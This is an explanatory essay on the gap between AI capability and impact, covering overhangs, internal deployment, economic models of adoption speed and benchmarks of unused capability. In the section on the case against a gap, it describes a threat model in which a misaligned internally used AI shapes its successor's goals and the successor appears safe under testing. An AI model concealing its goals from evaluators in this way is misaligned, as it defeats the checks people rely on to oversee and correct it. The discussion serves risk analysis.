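# Does a gap between AI capability and AI impact make the transition safer or more dangerous?

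## What is the gap between AI capability and impact, and why do people disagree about it?

AI systems can do more than people use them for. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, and impact is the change in the world, good or bad, that follows from its use. Capability leads to impact through diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use by people, firms and governments. A model that can review a contract or find an error in a program changes little until people use it, and everyday use can come months or decades after an ability is first demonstrated. Researchers who worry about AI disagree about whether a wide gap between capability and impact protects society or endangers it, partly because they use the word "gap" for several different things.

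### The path of one capability

Finding software flaws is a useful ability to trace because the dates of its early steps are known. Intruders can use a flaw to break in unless defenders find and repair it first. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began using Claude Mythos inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the AI Futures Notes blog. This is called internal deployment, which means that a company uses its own model, including for AI research. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced. Instead, it gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, a limited release meant to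 let defenders get ahead before other developers had comparable models. The public still had no access four months after internal use began.

So the first delay comes from a company's or government's decision about release. As examples of government decisions, the same post mentions US export controls on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Releasing a model doesn't repair any software by itself, though. Someone has to build the model into a tool that scans code and separates real flaws from false alarms. A security team has to adopt the tool, the software's maintainers have to write a repair, and a hospital that runs the software has to install it without stopping the machines that depend on it. The hospital benefits only when its own system no longer has the flaw. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Princeton computer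 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. An attacker needs only the model and one target that has not yet installed the repair.

Firms may also limit their use of AI because it is highly capable. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on security. Better AI makes the firm more productive, but a breach could cost more if the firm also gives the AI more authority over its systems and its internal controls lag behind. Where potential losses are high, the firm should sometimes deploy less AI as it improves, even after adjusting its security spending, which widens the gap between capability and impact. This result depends on the firm giving AI more authority as it becomes more capable, which the paper does not treat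 as inevitable.

### Two gaps, and a word that blurs them

A capability overhang is capability that a developer has released but most users do not yet use, as with the hospital that has not installed the repair. An internal-public gap is the difference between the strongest models a laboratory uses itself and those the public can use, as with the laboratory that has not released the model. The term "latent capability" covers both. User training, better products and reorganised work can shrink a capability overhang, but they do not give the public access to a model that its developer has not released.

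OpenAI has done much to popularise the phrase "capability overhang" and has used it in two ways. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI systems can do with the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them, and reports that heavy users draw on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as typical ones. A firm that used AI all day but gained little would have a gap in the first sense but not the second. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that people talk about such a gap to avoid admitting that the product does not clearly fit what customers want. If Evans is right, part of the overhang is ability that few people have a use for, and that part should not be counted as future benefit or future danger.

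"Overhang" also has an older sense. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) uses "capabilities overhang" for unexpected abilities that inventive users draw out of a model after its release. "Deployment overhang" is less common. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang*, an unsigned online entry, uses it for tools that are available but that few professionals use routinely, though the phrase could equally describe a model awaiting deployment. A reader who sees "the overhang is growing" may therefore have to work out whether users are slow to adopt AI or a laboratory is holding something back.

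The gap between internal and public models is also ambiguous. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may use a model internally before releasing it, as apparently happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or may never release it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse: whether outsiders have access to a model, and whether the laboratory trusts it with privileged work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. A publicly available model can still do that work, so releasing it closes the gap in access without removing the risks of internal use. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff doubt their companies' unreleased models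 can be released safely.

A compute overhang is computing power beyond what current AI development uses, which would allow a fast jump later. This term, too, is used in different ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does, so many copies of the first such system are soon running. *Taboo "compute overhang"* finds no agreed meaning and proposes, as the best candidate, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In both senses, the jump comes from systems that nobody has built yet, whereas a jump from a capability overhang only requires people to start using a system that already exists. If developers stopped training new models while factories kept making chips, the compute overhang could grow while the capability overhang shrank, as users caught up with the models they had.

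### The case for slow diffusion

Optimists about the gap argue that AI's harms, like its benefits, come from its use. If use spreads slowly, early mistakes happen in a few places, while few people depend on the technology, and engineers, courts and regulators can respond before it reaches everyone else.

The main statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that AI moves from laboratory to society in four stages, each with its own speed limits: invention (new methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use grows). Narayanan's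 slides for the essay give the large language model as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation.

Safety concerns limit how quickly organisations adopt complex models, which can fail in ways that tests miss. The two authors had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool from the medical software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, makes this sort of caution a legal requirement.

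Habits and organisations are slow to change for other reasons. Factories gained little from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign the whole layout around the production line and change how they hired, trained and managed workers. A free AI product can reach everyone on the day of its release, but people still need time to change how they work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) therefore distinguishes deployment from diffusion.

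Real-world conditions also slow product development. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data, but this took over two decades because each expansion had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for cases where a system can do a task, but not yet dependably enough for people to rely on it. Organisations also have much knowledge that nobody has written down, and privacy limits what they will share with AI companies. Some knowledge requires experiments on people, which societies will not and should not allow AI developers to scale up quickly.

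Slow adoption does not by itself make AI safe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on people handing over consequential decisions only to systems that have already done well at lesser ones. If a robot told to shop "as quickly as possible" stole the goods, people would stop using it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition and regulation also favor safer products, and they point to self-driving cars, where the careful Waymo prospered while Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise shut down. They acknowledge that this did not happen with social media, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product and regulators acted late. They also accept that very rapid adoption could outrun regulators, though they had seen no example of it in consequential tasks, and they leave military AI out of the analysis. They recommend investing in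 resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm.

The two write that their argument holds no matter how much progress in AI methods speeds up. Stronger models alone therefore do not refute it, but evidence that the limits on use no longer hold would.

### The case against a gap

The pessimistic view starts from the idea that people come to understand a technology by living with it. If strong systems accumulate unused or unseen, society gets experience only with weaker ones, and the stronger ones may then arrive all at once.

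OpenAI made an early version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It proposed iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems and learning from operating them, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right" on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work). In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, gives a small example of how secrecy can do harm. People are easier to fool if they don't know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, because they have less reason to distrust suspicious pictures.

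*Beware delaying public deployment* adds an argument specific to withheld models. Suppose a laboratory uses an AI internally for research, and that AI builds a more capable successor. If the first AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, it can shape the successor's goals. Safety checks before the successor's release then come too late, because its goals have already been shaped during internal use. The successor may be able to appear safe under testing, and competition will push towards releasing it anyway. Delaying release also keeps outside researchers, officials and the public from seeing what is coming. The post tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) likewise places internal use "upstream" of release, since choices that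 no outsider can scrutinise determine which systems the public gets, and when.

The two camps disagree about less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome caution in hospitals and courts, but they also oppose policies that confine powerful models to a few companies. The post's author objects to withheld models but doesn't criticize hospitals for being cautious. They disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe before it is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come from deployment, and that an AI that improves its own design still can't remove external obstacles. The post's author thinks research inside one company could determine the outcome. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

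### One gap, several risks

Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, is the clearest example of how a gap can make the transition either safer or more dangerous. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the "normal technology" account of jobs but not of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these had always been separate arguments. Slow diffusion explains why jobs change gradually, but it doesn't protect against attackers, who can cause harm without reorganising a company. How much harm they do depends on resilience and on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. A capability overhang among defenders therefore makes misuse worse. An internal-public gap may reduce misuse for a while if defenders get the model first. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes this for the near term, but calls the medium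 term unclear and expects delay to do harm in the long run.

For misalignment, these effects tend to reverse. A capability overhang may limit the damage from a flawed system because cautious users give it less to control. But a wide internal-public gap leaves few people in a position to notice the flaw. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems.

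Withholding models also concentrates power, because their owners can do things nobody else can. The same paper suggests that diffusion could help preserve checks on power. But wider access lets rival developers use a public model to speed up their own AI research or train on its outputs, which brings stronger systems sooner. The post arguing for prompt release calls this plausibly the biggest point against releasing promptly.

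Slow adoption of AI spreads job losses over time but also delays the economic gains. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expects daily life to stay "surprisingly constant" even as capabilities advance rapidly, because the way people live has so much inertia. That inertia protects workers only if it gives way gradually, since they can retrain or retire when job losses are spread over twenty years but mostly cannot when the losses come within two.

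## Do people learn to handle AI by waiting or by using it?

Slow diffusion protects people only if they get better at handling AI in the meantime. Some of that learning needs little more than time, as researchers run tests, legislators write rules, and people discover hidden dangers. But a hospital can learn which of a system's mistakes its nurses miss only by using the system on a ward, so delaying deployment wouldn't teach it that. Economists have modeled learning both as a result of time and as a result of use, and their advice about speed differs depending on which they assume.

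### When time teaches

The main economic argument for gradual adoption comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a "disaster", meaning that the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that halt production.

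Let μ (mu) be the probability that society gives to a disaster, as long as none has happened yet. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a rate of λ (lambda) per year. Each quiet year is therefore mild evidence that the technology is safe, and μ falls:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under this formula, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

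When a disaster strikes, sectors that use the new technology want to go back to the old one, but some can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The probability that sector *i* is stuck is η<sub>i</sub> (eta). Before any disaster, the sector should adopt the new technology if

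$$\alpha_i Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\,\lambda\,\eta_i\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}-\frac{(\alpha_i-\delta_i)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now. Q<sub>O</sub> and Q<sub>N</sub> are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α<sub>i</sub> is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster strikes at that moment (μλ) times the chance of being stuck (η<sub>i</sub>) times the loss from being stuck (the expression in brackets).

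That cost is the value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on, minus the net value of continuing with the new one. The damage per unit of the new technology's quality is δ<sub>i</sub> (delta). The main analysis assumes that δ<sub>i</sub> is at least as large as α<sub>i</sub>, so the damage from a stuck sector is at least as large as its output. The discount rate ρ (rho) measures how much less people value later output, and g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Dividing a yearly flow by the difference between the discount rate and the flow's growth rate gives the present value of that flow if it continues forever.

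If every sector could always switch back, η<sub>i</sub> and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old. So the case for waiting in this model comes from irreversibility combined with the chance to learn. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's productivity lead over the old grows, so the condition is met in one sector after another, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

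In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that use the new technology get stuck with it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damages grow with the technology's quality, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. And when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. Early on, the extra output can still outweigh these effects. With the example's numbers, the condition implies that about 5 per cent of sectors should have adopted the faster-growing technology after 20 years, against 3 per cent for the slower-growing one. After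 40 years, the figures are about 30 per cent for the faster-growing technology and 78 per cent for the slower-growing one.

This result holds only if damages are large and grow with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damages constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. They argue that many of AI's dangers grow with capability. That seems right for cyberattacks, but it is less clear for a harm like pupils losing practice at writing, which a mediocre chatbot can already cause.

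In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that harms society can still be profitable, as disinformation can be for a social media platform. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms in low-damage sectors adopt freely while a regulator makes firms in high-damage sectors wait.

### When use teaches

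In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, λ does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so a society that did not use it for twenty years would learn as much as one that used it everywhere. They assume this for simplicity and defend it by noting that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread.

The economist Joshua Gans calls learning about AI's harms without using it "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he instead models learning that depends on use, over two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability that the harm is discovered in the first period equals the share of possible AI use that society has adopted. If society waits and uses no AI, that probability is zero, and the regulator enters the second period knowing no more than before.

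Suppose, for illustration, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 3. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Over one period, full use has a small expected loss (1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05). But it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then drop a harmful technology, it has a 65 per cent chance of gaining another benefit of 1 in the second period and a 35 per cent chance of stopping with no further damage. This raises the expected total to about 0.54 (−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65), so even a regulator who expects a loss in the first period should adopt quickly.

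The result changes if society can't undo what it has adopted. A harmful technology then causes a further net loss of 2 in the second period, and full adoption loses about 0.10 overall. Adopting at half scale gains about 0.09, because it has a fair chance of revealing the harm and leaves society stuck with less of it. Gans finds the same pattern in general. When adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes optimists (those who would adopt anyway) more careful, but it can give pessimists a reason to try some AI. When adoption is reversible, learning from use favours faster adoption for both groups.

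A good deal therefore depends on how easily society can reverse a choice of technology, and the historical examples are mixed. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans notes that governments moved industry away from ozone-destroying refrigerants and leaded petrol once the harm was clear, even though the replacements cost more at the time. In nuclear power, by contrast, an early lead was hard to reverse. The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines helped that design dominate civilian power too, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer.

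Gans's assumption that information is proportional to use is as strong as the one it replaces. It implies that a trial covering 1 per cent of possible uses has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing a harm. If a small trial could reveal most of what matters, society could learn without adopting quickly. Gans accepts that tests before release work well for medicines and building materials, which behave in the world much as they do in the laboratory. Such tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as with a new social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but later alters how people treat each other.

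Individual firms also have to choose between waiting and using AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and concludes that a limited pilot makes sense when its lessons will still be useful after the current model is obsolete. The paper gives no general rule for whether to deploy faster or wait. Adoption figures can also mislead, according to the paper, because a firm with many small pilots may be failing to commit, or may be building skills that a firm with one large deployment lacks.

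Acemoglu and Lensman's extensions do not answer Gans, because beliefs in all of them still change with time alone. The extensions let sectors differ in how well AI suits them and how easily they can switch back, vary the size of damages, and compare taxes with sandboxes. In the published paper, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might increase risk or help people learn, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. The sandbox comes closest to an answer. In the model, it only holds back dangerous sectors, but if people learn from use, it would also give them experience where mistakes do the least damage. That experience might not carry over, since people would learn little about AI in a power grid from a shop's trouble with a chatbot.

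In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in one model, where society learns as the technology scales up and as time passes at a given scale. Some side effects appear only after heavy use has lasted long enough. The firm that controls the pace knows at least as much as the regulator but may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the technology can scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in.

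The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows. A firm that goes slower than the cap wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. The theorem doesn't give a number for the cap, which depends on how much people learn from each source. It also uses a single "technology level" for both capability and use, so it doesn't show whether a government should restrain the training of new models or their release.

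### Reaching the capability first

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He allows for a pause between building such a system and deploying it fully.

Bostrom's answer rests on strong assumptions. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it succeeds, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would accept far less risk, but Bostrom leaves that perspective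 for later work.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research is making the launch less dangerous. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people should wait as long as the yearly fall in risk saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

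Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can test it and use its abilities to help them. In his model, safety progress is very fast for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, slower for several years and very slow after that. The best plan is then often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

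The plan deliberately creates a gap between the AI a laboratory has internally and the AI the public can use, then closes it soon afterwards. During the pause, people learn from having the system in the laboratory. They could not learn the same things by waiting longer before the system exists, or from public use of weaker models. The plan therefore depends on whether the pause produces the burst of safety progress.

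*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when developers should add a fixed period of extra time for learning. Waiting for stronger models is better only if those models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have become outdated. In the paper's main scenario, learning first is best even if research becomes three times as productive over the period of rapid progress. A late pause is therefore hard to justify if most of what researchers learn from today's models also applies to later ones.

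Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. It could drive work to less scrupulous developers or, if it exempts national security, into the military. It could become a permanent ban. And it could leave a compute overhang, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends, before people have had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

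A leading developer that pauses on its own avoids many of these problems, but Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### When someone has to build the capacity

Some forms of preparedness don't come from waiting or from using AI. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose routine jobs to AI and join a queue for retraining. In the model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve with speed κ. The largest yearly flow of displaced workers equals the share of jobs that AI eventually replaces times κ, divided by four. If AI eventually replaces a fifth of jobs and κ is 0.2, the peak is 1 per cent of the working-age population a year. Doubling the speed doubles the peak, but the total number of displaced workers stays the same.

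Training centres can take only so many people at once. When the queue lengthens and pay in the remaining jobs falls, some workers give up and leave the labour force for good. Firms ignore the congestion they cause, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. The best speed of adoption is higher where training centres can take more workers. Levy Yeyati concludes that governments should invest in retraining and then let adoption accelerate.

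The model probably overstates how much governments should slow adoption. It assumes that discouraged workers never return to the labor force, leaves out retraining by employers, and gives little weight to the wage gains from higher output. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that including those gains would bring the best speed of adoption closer to the market's. The complementarity between adoption speed and training capacity is more believable, and it qualifies the claim that slow diffusion gives workers time to adapt. Ten years of slow adoption will lower the peak in job losses, but if the government adds no training places in those years, workers will be no better able to cope with a later acceleration.

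### The same two paths under different assumptions

A made-up example illustrates how much the answer depends on where preparedness comes from. Suppose AI use over four years is either 10, 10, 10 and 100 (slow, then a jump) or 20, 50, 80 and 100 (gradual). Preparedness starts at zero. Each year's shortfall is use minus preparedness, or zero if people are fully prepared, and the harm is the shortfall squared.

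If preparedness comes from time, it grows by 20 a year whatever people do. If it comes from use, it grows by half of each year's use.

| Source of preparedness | Path | Shortfall in years 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Slow, then a jump | 10, 0, 0, 40 | 1,700 |
| Time | Gradual | 20, 30, 40, 40 | 4,500 |
| Use | Slow, then a jump | 10, 5, 0, 85 | 7,350 |
| Use | Gradual | 20, 40, 45, 25 | 4,650 |

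If people learn to handle AI by waiting, they are equally prepared by the fourth year on both paths, and the gradual path has only exposed more of them to harm before then. If they learn by using it, their preparedness when the jump comes is only 15 on the slow path, compared with 75 on the gradual path. Almost all of the slow path's harm then falls in the year of the jump.

If the jump never happens, slow use is far safer than gradual use. Use stays at 10 in all four years, and total harm is 125, compared with 4,650 on the gradual path. People also get much less benefit from AI under slow use, which the example leaves out. On these numbers, gradual use does less harm on average only if the jump is more than about 63 per cent likely.

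The result also depends on harm growing faster than the shortfall. If people learn by using AI and the shortfall isn't squared, total harm is 100 on the slow path and 130 on the gradual one, so slow use is less harmful even with the jump. The two paths are equally harmful when the shortfall is raised to the power of about 1.4. Harm grows this steeply when emergencies compete for the same help. A team that can repair one hospital's computers in a week can't repair thirty hospitals' computers at once, and patients at the other hospitals have nowhere to go. Harm from small frauds may just add up, so that many frauds in one year would be no worse than the same number spread over four.

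The example also assumes that experience with earlier systems prepares people for the ones that arrive in the jump. If the new systems fail in unfamiliar ways, each unit of use adds less than the assumed half unit of useful preparedness. Evidence about what developers have learned from past releases can help estimate how much less. If each unit of use adds only a quarter unit, the gradual path does more harm than the slow path (about 10,240 versus 8,740), even though the jump still comes.

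## How much AI capability is available but unused?

The more existing AI capability people leave unused, the further AI use could jump without any new model. Nobody can measure this unused capability directly, so researchers compare heavy users with typical ones, compare the tasks AI could help with to the tasks people use it for, grade AI on whole pieces of paid work, or test how much an existing model improves with a better setup. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because each method counts something different as capability.

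### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's estimate in *Ending the Capability Overhang* is based on reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually take more of them, so OpenAI uses the count as a sign of how deeply people use the model. It compares power users with typical users only among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month and all have the same reasoning models and tools. A "power user" is at the 95th percentile of reasoning use, and a typical user is at the median.

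Power users ask harder questions, which use almost three times as much reasoning per message. This accounts for much of the sevenfold difference between them and typical subscribers, and the rest comes from asking more often. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much reasoning in total as the typical subscriber, even without counting Codex, the company's coding tool. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19 per cent had never used data analysis and 14 per cent had never used reasoning.

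OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries. Subscribers in the leading countries use about three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones, and the differences are largest in coding. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank highest, ahead of many richer countries. That ranking probably partly reflects who subscribes, since a $20 subscription is expensive in a poorer country and the people who pay for it are likely to be keen. The comparison also leaves out everyone without a subscription. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption above 50 per cent of the population in some countries and probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

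The main flaw in OpenAI's ratio is that it doesn't measure capability. It would stay at seven if a new model could do twice as much but everyone used AI as before, and also if everyone doubled their use. A long chain of reasoning about a trivial puzzle also counts as much as one about a patient's treatment. OpenAI accepts that the count is an imperfect proxy, but argues that the true overhang is larger because the comparison leaves out the most advanced subscribers and everything available only to software developers. The figures are also dated. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled.

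OpenAI has a commercial interest in this way of describing the problem. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) presented the findings together with an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments bring AI into schools, health care and public services. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme. He warns that countries which don't catch up may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse, and a government that believes this has a reason to sign up. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference in February 2026 that closing the gap was the biggest story in AI that year, according to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He attributed the gap to workers giving AI tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or far too big.

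In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans blames the product instead. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only about 5 per cent paid, and 80 per cent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. These figures lead Evans to suspect that talk of a "capability gap" hides weak demand. Someone who can't think of anything to ask on an ordinary day may not use a better model any more often, and a chatbot may be the wrong tool for what that person needs.

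Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Much of this use is shallow, and Evans and OpenAI disagree about why. If OpenAI is right, training and wider access should deepen use of the models people already have. If Evans is right, use will stay shallow until someone builds products around particular jobs, and may then grow quickly with little training. The heavy use among OpenAI's own staff fits both explanations, because they know the tools very well and much of their work is coding, for which good products already exist.

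### Tasks AI could help with and tasks people give it

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduce a measure called observed exposure to compare how people use AI with an estimate of what it could do. They start from a list of the tasks in each occupation and ask which of them a language model could in theory speed up. They then look at records of what people use Claude for, and give more weight to uses in which Claude does the task itself than to uses in which it assists a person.

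*Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*, a summary of the study, gives a theoretical figure of 94 per cent and an observed figure of 33 per cent for computer and mathematical occupations. Office and administrative jobs have a theoretical figure of 90 per cent. The headline of a *Fortune* report, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026), called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" possible. That reading treats the 61-point gap in computer and mathematical occupations as future job losses.

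The theoretical figure comes from a test in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). A task passes if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without loss of quality. Passing doesn't mean that AI could replace the worker. A lawyer who drafts a contract in two hours instead of four still has a job, and still has to read the draft. The ratings also date from 2023, when models were much weaker, so raters may have missed tasks that AI can now do.

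The observed figure counts only use of Claude, so it can overstate the gap by treating tasks that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini as unused. It can also understate the gap, because a task can count as used when only a minority of the people in the job hand it to Claude, and nobody knows which error is larger.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, examined whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few kinds of task ("crashing waves") or steadily across many ("rising tides"). It collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and found mostly rising tides. If that holds, each new model adds a little unused ability to many jobs at once, and AI shouldn't suddenly become able to do all the work of any single profession. The study covers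 only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so it can't give a figure for the whole economy.

### Whole pieces of work

A model can speed up a task without being able to finish it to a standard that someone would pay for. Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings in their own results.

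Mantell and Stewart (2026) had described the method a month earlier in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch tested models on 11 tasks from its daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked each result against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The best models then scored 65 per cent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against concluding that the models were two thirds of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

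AI did become good enough at one task, making basic charts. Epoch removed this task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got the charts right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So an organisation that follows AI closely began using a model for this task soon after it became good enough. However, Epoch is a small research group with its own house style, and 11 tasks can't represent the economy.

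The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work, comparing it with what the professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. Stronger models have been released since then.

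Estimates of how much capability is unused can depend heavily on the test. OpenAI cites its own benchmark, GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on about 70 per cent of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The same model passed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some of the difference arises because those projects include 3D design, animation and audio, which are hard for language models. Even a high score on either test would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. The three leading models now score between 69 and 76 per cent on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to track real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas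 much of a professional's time is spent working out what the task is.

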